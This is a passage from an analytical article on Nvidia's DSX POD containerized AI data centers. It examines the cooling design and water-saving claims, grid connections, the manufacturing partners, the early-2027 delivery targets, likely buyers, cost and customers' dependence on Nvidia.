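An early connection also requires a utility that offers one to flexible customers and trusts them to cut back. If the software fails when the grid is most strained, the utility may have to cut off power to other customers. It will probably want penalties in the contract, its own switch to disconnect the site, or a record of good performance in real emergencies rather than simulated ones. Owners can make cutbacks more reliable by adding equipment. According to IT-Online, the plan that Nvidia and Emerald AI have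 drawn up with energy companies allows for generators and storage on the site, which would power the computers until the full grid connection is ready and support the grid afterward. Such a site could draw less power from the grid without slowing its GPUs, but the owner would have to pay for this equipment as well as the software.

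## The cooling design and the water estimate

EconoTimes reported that Nvidia's figure of 54 million liters of water saved each day compares a hypothetical two-gigawatt site cooled by dry coolers with one that uses conventional cooling towers. The figure was calculated for the wider DSX cooling design, not measured on a DSX POD. At Nvidia's power rating per container, two gigawatts would power the racks in about 865 containers.

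### From the chip to the outside air

Heat leaves the building through two separate loops of liquid. In the rack loop, coolant flows through cold plates, which are metal plates on the processors. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says the coolant can enter at up to 45°C and leaves at roughly 55°C. The processors run hotter than the coolant but within their limits, so they don't have to slow down.

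The coolant then reaches a heat exchanger, where metal walls separate it from the site's water. Heat crosses the walls only if the site's water is cooler than the coolant. Nvidia cites a unit from CoolIT Systems that can transfer two megawatts with a temperature difference of 5°C, so the site's water would have to arrive at 40°C to bring the coolant back down to 45°C. Pumps send the warmed water outdoors to the dry coolers, where fans cool it by blowing air across finned tubes, and the water then returns to the heat exchanger. Both loops are closed, so they lose almost no water.

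A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, and in practice the water stays somewhat warmer. If the difference is 5 to 10°C, the system can run without refrigeration until the outside air reaches 30 to 35°C. If the site's water had to be at 20°C, as it might for equipment that needs cool air, the limit would be only 10 to 15°C. Outside air can therefore cool hotter liquid for more hours of the year. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that raising the temperature to 45°C was the exciting part of Nvidia's design.

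This is a fairly small step from Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, which already accepted water at up to 40°C and for which one cooling company had built systems designed for 44°C (Haddon, 2026, *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?*).

A cooling tower instead exposes warm water to moving air, and some of the water evaporates, taking heat from the rest. This can cool the water below the air temperature. On a 40°C day with 15% humidity, evaporation can bring water down toward 21°C, while a dry cooler can't get below 40°C. Towers therefore have their biggest advantage in hot, dry places, where water is often scarcest.

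### Checking the 54 million liters

Two gigawatts running for a day is 48 million kilowatt-hours, so a saving of 54 million liters works out to about 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour.

The number appears to come from multiplying water use per megawatt by 2,000 megawatts. In June, Nvidia said that conventional systems with cooling towers consume roughly 2.6 million gallons (9.8 million liters) per megawatt per year, and that its own design could reduce this to near zero. At the conventional rate, 2,000 megawatts would consume 53.9 million liters a day. The estimate equals the towers' full consumption, with nothing subtracted for the dry coolers.

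Nvidia hasn't exaggerated how much water a busy cooling tower uses. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat purely by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water. Nvidia's baseline is three-quarters of that, which is reasonable because a tower loses some heat by warming the air, especially in winter. The tower also has to drain some water because evaporation leaves minerals behind. If it drains one liter for every three it evaporates, a tower cooling purely by evaporation would take in two liters per kilowatt-hour.

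The estimate assumes a very busy site, though. In Nscale's tests of the power-shifting software, the computers drew 63% to 75% of the power reserved for them. If a two-gigawatt site did the same, it would save 34 to 41 million liters of water a day, unless Nvidia's baseline already allows for unused capacity.

Nvidia also compares the saving to the daily water use of 180,000 households (Gibson, 2026, *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform*). That works out to 300 liters a day per household, which is reasonable for Europe. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimates that an American family uses more than 1,100 liters a day, so the same water would supply fewer than 50,000 American families.

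### What the owner would have built instead

Air-cooled chillers, which release heat to the air without evaporating water, are more common than cooling towers. Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025) reports a survey in which 35% of 400 respondents mainly used these chillers and no other method exceeded 22%. The survey counted respondents rather than megawatts, and towers may be more common at the largest sites.

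Published figures for water use also vary widely. The industry's measure is water usage effectiveness, the liters of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers consume. Amazon reports 0.12 liters for its data centers in 2025, against an industry average of 0.84. The table shows how much water a two-gigawatt site would save each day by going from each of these rates to zero:

| Starting point | Liters per kWh | Saving at 2 GW, million liters a day |
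|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024, in Amazon's comparison | 1.15 | 55 |
| Nvidia's cooling-tower baseline | 1.12 | 54 |
| Industry average cited by Amazon | 0.84 | 40 |
| EU average | 0.32 | 15 |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 0.27 | 13 |
| Meta, 2024, in Amazon's comparison | 0.19 | 9 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 0.12 | 6 |

The Google and Meta figures come from TechRadar, the Microsoft figure from Trellis, and the European average from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs border and security databases.

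These rates aren't strictly comparable because Amazon's *Water stewardship* counts water withdrawn, while Nvidia's baseline refers to water consumed. Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* explains that a site may later return water it withdraws, but loses water it consumes, mostly through evaporation. Seven of the 20 operators Koomey reviewed publish no rate. (Amazon's cloud business paid for the review, though Koomey says the authors had full editorial independence.) Google hasn't published a rate either, according to Trellis, so others have to calculate one. European averages are also incomplete. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* reports that a European Commission survey covered only about 36% of eligible data centers.

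A company's average is also a poor guide to how much water a new AI site would use. Amazon cools its data centers with outside air about 90% of the time, which works for ordinary servers but not for a 330-kilowatt rack. Vera Rubin racks need liquid cooling, but operators can choose how to release the heat outdoors, and cooling towers are only one option.

Microsoft's 2024 data center design circulates liquid between the servers and chillers in a closed loop, with no evaporation. Microsoft expects this to save more than 125 million liters of water a year per data center, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report*. At Nvidia's baseline rate, a data center of only 13 megawatts would use that much water for cooling. At Microsoft's own 2024 rate of 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour, it would take a data center of about 48 megawatts, which is a more likely size. Microsoft was evidently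 comparing the design with its existing data centers, which use about a quarter as much water as Nvidia's baseline.

Nvidia's design would save hardly any water on site compared with Microsoft's, but it would save electricity because the chillers would run less often or not at all. In a cold climate, it might not save much of either. Verne, whose Icelandic campus houses Nscale's test cluster, told Haddon that it had been cooling data centers in the Nordic countries without chillers for some time.

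### Hot days, fans and land

In January 2026 Huang said of Vera Rubin that "no water chillers are necessary", and shares in chiller makers fell by as much as 10%. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) argues that data centers still need them. Nvidia itself allows for some chiller use. Ali Heydari, who directs its data center cooling, said chillers might be needed for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates, and the company names Phoenix as a difficult location. Its example 250-megawatt site includes chillers.

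One percent of a year is about 88 hours, but the owner has to buy enough chillers for the hottest of those hours and reserve the power to run them. Suppose that on a very hot afternoon, water returns from a full container at 50°C and the dry coolers can only bring it down to 45°C, which removes half the heat. Chillers must remove the other half, about 1.2 megawatts. If they use one unit of electricity for every five units of heat, they need about 230 kilowatts, or 10% of what the racks use. Every other container in the yard needs the same extra power at that moment, when the surrounding city's air conditioners also need power.

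The owner could slow the GPUs instead, since they turn nearly all their power into heat. Halving the output for 88 hours would reduce a year's production by about 0.5%. That may be cheaper than chillers for a company training models, but unacceptable to one serving customers.

Amazon takes a third approach and evaporates water only in the hottest weather. It says it needs water for cooling just 3% of the year in Ohio. A two-gigawatt site that relied entirely on evaporation for 1% of the year would use an average of about 0.7 million liters a day, compared with Nvidia's 54 million. But on the hot days it could need up to 72 million liters, possibly during a drought, and the local water company would have to build enough capacity to supply that peak.

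Customers may also choose to run the liquid cooler than the maximum Nvidia allows. Eric Williams of Compass Datacenters, which builds sites for large cloud companies, told Haddon that these companies often run some workloads at lower temperatures to keep performance consistent and reduce risk. Their halls also hold storage, network gear and non-Nvidia chips, which may need cooler liquid or air. Compass designs for 80% liquid cooling and 20% air. Mixed equipment should be less of a problem in a DSX POD container, because Nvidia designs its Vera Rubin racks to share cooling limits. But storage or other equipment elsewhere on the site may still need its own cooling.

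If air warms by 10°C as it passes through the dry coolers, removing 2.3 megawatts of heat takes about 200 cubic meters of air a second. Assuming typical resistance and fan efficiency, the fans would draw around 50 kilowatts at full speed, or about 2% of the racks' power. They use much less on cool days, when they can run slower, because fan power falls roughly with the cube of speed, so half the airflow takes about an eighth of the power.

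All that air also needs space. At three meters a second, it would have to pass through about 67 square meters of finned tubes, more than twice the floor area of a 40-foot container. Manufacturers fold the tubes into a V shape to save ground, but the units still need room around them. A dry cooler that draws in another's exhaust performs as if the weather were several degrees hotter, which could make the chillers start early. At a site with dozens of containers, the coolers may determine how closely the containers can stand.

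Hotter liquid allows for smaller heat-rejection equipment. The chief technology officer of DCX, a cooling company, told Haddon that using 45°C water instead of 35°C water could cut spending on this equipment by a third in a moderate climate such as Northern Virginia's. The owner has to install the equipment before the containers arrive, so a smaller order could also help get the site ready sooner.

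### Water used to make the electricity

Power plants consume water too, because most plants that burn fuel use steam and have to cool it. Quartz (2026) puts this consumption at 1.17 liters per kilowatt-hour for natural gas and 2.2 for coal. If such gas plants supplied all the power for a two-gigawatt site, they would consume 56 million liters a day, slightly more than Nvidia's design would save on site. Coal plants would consume 106 million. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water.

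Critics cited by Quartz say the on-site savings cover only a quarter to a third of the water a typical AI data center consumes across its supply chain. Nvidia's tower baseline and the power-plant figures give a higher share, about half with gas and a third with coal, but they leave out the water used to make chips. By either estimate, "zero water" describes only on-site use and excludes the water used to generate the data center's electricity. Josh Parker, Nvidia's chief sustainability officer, has called the industry's water problem "largely solved". That is hard to defend while, according to the International Energy Agency, fossil fuels supply about half of data centers' electricity.

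Dry coolers save water overall, even counting the extra water used at the power plant. Fans that add 2% to electricity demand would cause a gas plant to consume about 0.02 extra liters for each kilowatt-hour of computing, while the site saves 1.1 liters. Even chillers running all year would save water overall. To cancel the saving, the cooling system would have to increase electricity use by 96% of the computing load with gas, or 51% with coal. Pulse 2.0's *Amazon Says Its Data Centers Are More Than Seven Times More Water* reports Amazon's estimate that chillers generally need 25% to 35% more electricity. That is well below either threshold, even if the percentage refers to the whole site's electricity and not just the part used for cooling.

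The harder trade-off is between water and computing power, because at a site with a fixed grid connection, electricity used for chillers can't run GPUs. In Phoenix, water is scarce and hot weather makes dry cooling difficult. Quartz reports that data centers' use of cooling water in the area is on course to rise by 870%. An owner there could save a great deal of water with dry coolers, but would have to reserve more power for chillers than an owner in Scotland.

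Lower bills are a weak reason to choose the design. Nvidia says a 50-megawatt site can save more than $4 million a year in cooling energy and water by moving to liquid cooling, or about $80,000 per megawatt. It gave the same figure for an earlier generation of racks, so the saving can't be attributed to the 45°C limit. Huang estimates annual revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt, or $40 million per megawatt. At that rate, freeing 1% of a site's power for more GPUs would bring in about $400,000 a year per megawatt, five times the saving on cooling, before the cost of the GPUs.

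## Partners, deliveries and likely buyers

Nvidia has 17 partners for DSX POD but, as of early December 2026, no publicly announced customer. ServerNews names seven of them: Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Bull, which make computers, and Schneider Electric, Vertiv and Eaton, which make power and cooling equipment. Foxconn, a contract manufacturer that assembles products for other companies to sell, will build the first containers.

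### What the partners bring

The computer makers already sell large AI systems to the kinds of organizations that might want a container. Of these partners, the French company Bull has the most relevant experience. Under its previous name, Eviden, it helped build JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia processors in some 50 prefabricated modules. JUPITER took almost two years from contract to opening, in September 2025, but that includes development and site work, so it isn't comparable with Nvidia's 14 days.

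Eaton, Schneider and Vertiv all contributed to the Vera Rubin DSX design that Nvidia released in March. Eaton bought Fibrebond, an American maker of factory-built enclosures for electrical equipment, in 2025. Schneider and Vertiv sell their own prefabricated AI modules. CIO Africa's *Vertiv brings converged physical infrastructure to NVIDIA Vera Rubin DSX AI factories* describes Vertiv's approach as repeatable building blocks that should improve speed, efficiency and reliability. Vertiv can sell equipment whether customers choose its modules, DSX POD or an ordinary building, so its partnership isn't strong evidence that it expects containers to win.

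Foxconn, the most publicly involved partner, displayed a container in the fall, and Nvidia has named it as the first manufacturer. Tu says other Taiwanese companies are also racing into data center integration. Quanta and Wistron, which both assemble Nvidia systems, are obvious candidates. Wistron also has a Texas plant, which Nvidia announced alongside Foxconn's in 2025. It is unclear whether either company is among the 17.

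Some companies have offered only support, which does not imply an order. DayOne (2026), a Singapore-based data center developer, announced the day after the Berlin launch that it "supports" the design, and used the occasion to promote its own modular platforms.

| Company | Job | Public step so far | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Contract manufacturer | Displayed a container and will build the first ones in Houston | Product with a target date |
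| Dell | Computer maker | Supplies servers for Vera Rubin racks now in use | Partnership, with a related product on sale |
| HPE, Lenovo, Bull | Computer makers | Joined as DSX POD partners | Partnership |
| Schneider Electric, Vertiv | Power and cooling suppliers | Joined as partners and sell their own modules | Partnership, with a rival product on sale |
| Eaton | Power supplier | Joined as a partner and contributed to the March design | Partnership |
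| DayOne | Data center developer | Announced support | Statement of support |

### Who does the work, and who pays for a failure

Nvidia's partners do everything after the design, from manufacturing to servicing. Customers will therefore buy a Foxconn or Dell product based on Nvidia's design, and versions may differ between partners. Huang called this arrangement a transformation of the supply chain, according to Yicai.

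The partners' work includes what Nvidia calls regional engineering, which involves meeting local rules as well as fitting the right plugs. European Union safety rules for low-voltage equipment apply to direct current between 75 and 1,500 volts, so they cover the container's 800-volt input. American inspectors use different electrical codes. Local authorities also have to decide whether a container that technicians regularly enter is a machine or a building, which could affect its fire protection, exits and permits. A partner that gets one version approved can reuse much of the paperwork, but only in places with similar rules.

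Responsibility for a fault is clear in simple cases. If a factory-made pipe joint leaks, the builder should repair it. If a GPU is defective, the customer would normally go to the builder, which would then claim against Nvidia. If the site's electrical equipment supplies too high a voltage to the container, the owner has to claim against whoever installed that equipment.

Responsibility for faults at the boundary is harder to assign. If a joint passes its factory test but leaks a month after delivery, the builder might blame the owner's foundation for being slightly uneven, the foundation contractor might blame the trucking company, and the trucking company might blame a design that Nvidia wrote and the builder modified. Conventional projects often have more of these disputes, because more companies work on each hall. One company is responsible for everything inside the container, but the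 owner still needs a contract that covers the connections and the journey.

A repair also costs much less than the time lost. At Huang's estimate of $40 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, a 2.3-megawatt container would bring in about $92 million a year, or $250,000 a day. The lower rate implied by Nscale's contracts gives about $64,000 a day. Equipment warranties usually cover parts and labor but not lost income. Unless the partner agrees to pay for delays, the customer carries most of the financial risk, including the risk that 14 days turns into 60.

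### Is early 2027 realistic?

In Berlin in October, Nvidia set early 2027 as the target for its partners' deliveries worldwide, according to EconoTimes. It gave the same date on 1 December when it announced Foxconn's role, Yicai reported. The December announcement is more specific about who will build the first containers and where, but it covers only one company and one factory.

If "early 2027" means by the end of March, Foxconn had four months left when Nvidia made the December announcement. Foxconn has the advantage of already assembling Nvidia's rack systems, and DIGITIMES describes its container as a step toward mass production of Nvidia's modular design. But a container on display may never have run at full power, and Foxconn must still prove that the finished product can withstand transport by truck.

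The first customer also needs a site with an 800-volt supply, or the container could arrive on time and go unused. A photograph of a container leaving Houston would therefore confirm that the delivery target was met, but not the 14-day claim.

One container would technically meet the target, but Nvidia's intended customers need far more. A 300-megawatt site needs about 130 containers. Foxconn would take two and a half years to fill that order at one container a week, and would have to finish five a week to fill it in six months. At that faster rate, testing each container at full power for a week would require about 11.6 megawatts at the factory.

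A first delivery in early 2027 therefore looks plausible, but a large site running entirely on DSX POD containers by mid-2027 looks unlikely unless several partners are much further along than they have said.

### The supply of Vera Rubin racks

The computers themselves are already reaching customers. In November, Nscale switched on Vera Rubin systems that use Dell's PowerEdge XE9812 servers. Nscale didn't say where they were, but it expects to install more around the world in the coming months, Telecompaper reported. Google Cloud also planned to start renting out NVL72s in November, according to a ServerNews headline. Unlike many announced AI products, DSX POD therefore doesn't have to wait for a new chip.

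Containers don't increase the supply of racks, though, so container builders will compete with cloud companies that ordered early and have data halls ready. Nvidia will have a lot of influence over who gets the racks, and it may favor the first containers because it wants the product to succeed. If so, an early delivery would be a poor guide to how long later customers will wait.

Nvidia and its suppliers aim to raise capacity for substrates to 2.5 times the present level over three years, according to ServerNews. A substrate is the small, dense circuit board under a chip that links its tiny contacts to the larger ones on the main board. Substrate capacity is due to grow more slowly than advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit and is planned to increase by more than 300% by 2028. The gap is much larger with optical switch parts, whose output is due to rise 15-fold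 by mid-2027 and then double by the end of 2028.

These growth rates are hard to reconcile, because every packaged GPU needs a substrate. Growing 2.5-fold in three years means about 36% a year, so substrate capacity would roughly double by the end of 2028, while packaging capacity would at least quadruple. Perhaps substrate makers have spare capacity now, or the packaging figure covers only the newest methods. Otherwise, substrates could limit how many GPUs Nvidia can ship.

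The optical figure is less surprising because the technology is new and production is starting from a low level. The timing matters more, because the first containers are due before the increase is complete and early buyers would be ordering while these parts are still scarce. A 43-container site with a full-speed network needs nearly 700 switches for the first layer alone. An operator who can't get enough switches could still serve AI models from each container separately, then join the containers into a single cluster for training later.

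### Large operators or small ones?

Nvidia is aiming at operators who want to add hundreds of megawatts quickly. ServerNews reports that analysts at IDC, a market research firm, see different uses for the design: sovereign projects that need physically isolated equipment, smaller AI projects with specialized tasks, and edge sites that need a complete system.

"Sovereign" here refers to governments and companies in sensitive industries that want to keep their computing under their own country's control. A container suits them partly because it has its own walls, doors and power feed. A defense ministry could put one inside an existing base and keep it off outside networks. But the ministry would then need technicians with security clearance, since the partner couldn't diagnose faults remotely. It would still depend on an American company for the chips.

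IDC's smaller projects are still large by most standards other than Nvidia's. Eleven containers could hold as many GPUs as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Still, a university, drug company or carmaker might well want one or two containers. These buyers often have no suitable data hall, and containers would save them from building one. They may also find it easier to prepare a site, because a factory or large campus may already have a few megawatts to spare, while hardly any site has 300. The 14-day claim might therefore come true first for these smaller customers, whom Nvidia emphasizes least.

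The edge is the least convincing of IDC's three uses. Many edge sites have power for only a few racks of ordinary servers, but a DSX POD container needs 2.3 megawatts before cooling. Chang treats DSX POD as fundamentally different from the edge modules that Microsoft and AWS sell. That view fits the published specifications better than IDC's. Still, a partner could make a smaller version, and a port or a car factory full of robots might have enough power for the standard one.

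Large and small buyers also want different equipment in the container. An operator with 130 containers can house storage separately and would rather fill every rack position with GPUs. A hospital with one container needs storage and network equipment inside it or in a second container beside it. Partners can offer both versions, but each new version takes engineering time and makes the design less standard. The large operator will probably also get served first, because a builder with limited factory space has good reason to prefer one order for 130 containers to 130 single-container orders.

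Specialist cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda seem the most likely early buyers at large scale. They rent out Nvidia hardware, need to meet delivery dates in their contracts, and don't have Microsoft's long experience of building its own data halls. Nvidia says DSX also serves "Land/Power/Shell" providers, which are landlords that supply a site, electricity and an empty building. With DSX POD, such a landlord could leave out the building and rent out a prepared yard. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* describes partnerships with Lancium and Cloverleaf, which develop data center sites with power and could help with this.

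Nvidia has invested in both Nscale and Lambda. An order from either would be useful evidence that the containers make commercial sense, but weaker than an order from a company with no financial ties to Nvidia, because it could also mean that Nvidia is helping its own customers try out a new product. A second order from the same buyer, after it had run the first containers for a few months, would be more informative.

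### Why Nvidia launched it in Berlin

Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and is short of computers for its AI developers. In *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026), Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst says that "the big bottleneck is compute". General Catalyst invests in AI companies that need computers, so it has an interest in getting more computers built, but Europe's small share supports her point.

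If the world's capacity doubled, Europe would have to quadruple its own just to reach a 10% share. For Nvidia, Europe is a large market where buying has barely begun. ServerNews reports that the design is meant for worldwide use, and that Nvidia chose Berlin because its managers consider modular, quickly deployed infrastructure important for AI in Europe.

Huang said in Berlin that Nvidia had also invested $10 billion in European startups and partners in the past year. Tsai (2026), in *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction*, instead reports that the company has committed nearly $10 billion, after recently adding $2 billion. Commitments can take years to pay out, so Nvidia may have paid less than that so far. Some of the money will presumably return to Nvidia when these companies buy or rent its processors. At Huang's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion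 would pay for 200 megawatts of AI data centers, though much of the money is going to companies that build other things.

European governments are also potential customers. NVIDIA (2026) counted 35 supercomputers using its technology in development across Europe in June, a record. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted to help build several "gigafactories", AI data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were Rubin GPUs, one gigafactory would need about 200 containers and 460 megawatts for its racks. Nvidia's and IDC's views of the market could both be right here, since a gigafactory would be both sovereign and very large.

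Public projects move slowly for reasons unrelated to assembly. Governments must agree on funding, choose a location and run a tender, and at a crowded European site the wait for power can be longer than all of these. EU rules also generally prevent public buyers from writing a tender around one brand unless they accept equivalents. A standard design with many builders helps a little because Bull, HPE and Lenovo could all bid, but they would all be offering Nvidia's chips.

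The DSX POD was launched in Berlin, but the first units will come from Texas. A container ship takes about three weeks to get from Houston to northern Europe, longer than the 14 days Nvidia allows for deployment. The voyage needn't delay a project if the container leaves early enough, but it adds freight costs and exposes the equipment to weeks of vibration and salt air. Bull has a factory in France and Lenovo has one in Hungary. Production there would avoid the crossing, if either company decides to build containers at those sites.

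Many European companies are adopting parts of the wider DSX platform, as EconoTimes reported in October, but that adoption isn't evidence of demand for containers.

### The price, and dependence on Nvidia

Neither Nvidia nor its partners have published a price. Based on Huang's price per gigawatt, a container and its share of the site would cost roughly $115 million, or about $63 million if the operator fits in as many GPUs per gigawatt as Nvidia suggested in August.

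Besides the container and the site work, the buyer has to pay for freight, cranes, a service contract and spare parts, and eventually for removing or refilling the container. A conventional project has most of these costs too, plus the cost of a building. A buyer would need quotes for both options at the same site to tell which is cheaper.

At 10% annual interest, having a site ready 5.5 months earlier saves about 4.6% of its cost, or between $3 million and $5 million per container. Even a shell several times as expensive as HP's $600,000 one might pay for itself. But if a conventional builder works ahead while waiting for power, the container might save only 1.5 months, worth about $0.8 million to $1.4 million, and an expensive shell could easily cost that much. In either case, a buyer who would lose a large contract by being late could justify paying much more for speed.

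Dependence on Nvidia is the more serious objection. Having many builders protects a customer if one of them is late, charges too much or goes out of business, but it gives much less protection against Nvidia's prices. In 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's products account for about $35 billion of a one-gigawatt site costing $50 billion or a little more. If competition among builders cut all the other costs by 10%, the total would fall by only about 3%.

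An ordinary hall with enough power and cooling can hold Nvidia racks this year and another company's racks later, which gives its owner some bargaining power. A yard of DSX POD foundations gives its owner much less, unless rival chipmakers adopt the same connections. Cloud companies that already use only Nvidia hardware may not mind, since their customers ask for it and their software runs on it. Dependence on Nvidia is less of a worry with the software that operates the site, DSX OS, which Nvidia describes as open source and modular. In June, Nvidia listed Red Hat, Mirantis and Vultr among the companies adopting parts of it.

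Nvidia's influence also extends to finance. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) describes a $500 billion capital initiative and an effort to have investors treat computing equipment as infrastructure, like a power station or a toll road. This could help smaller operators that banks would otherwise turn away, but it could also leave operators dependent on Nvidia for chips, building design and financing. If demand for AI computing fell, they could have problems with all three at once.

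The claimed benefit of having many builders depends on whether their containers are interchangeable. Nvidia promises standard interfaces, but it also expects partners to customize the power and cooling. If a Dell container doesn't fit the pipes and cables laid for a Foxconn one, an owner who bought the first batch from Foxconn has little choice of supplier for the second. A buyer can check this before construction starts by sending the same site drawing to two partners and asking both to guarantee that their containers will fit it.
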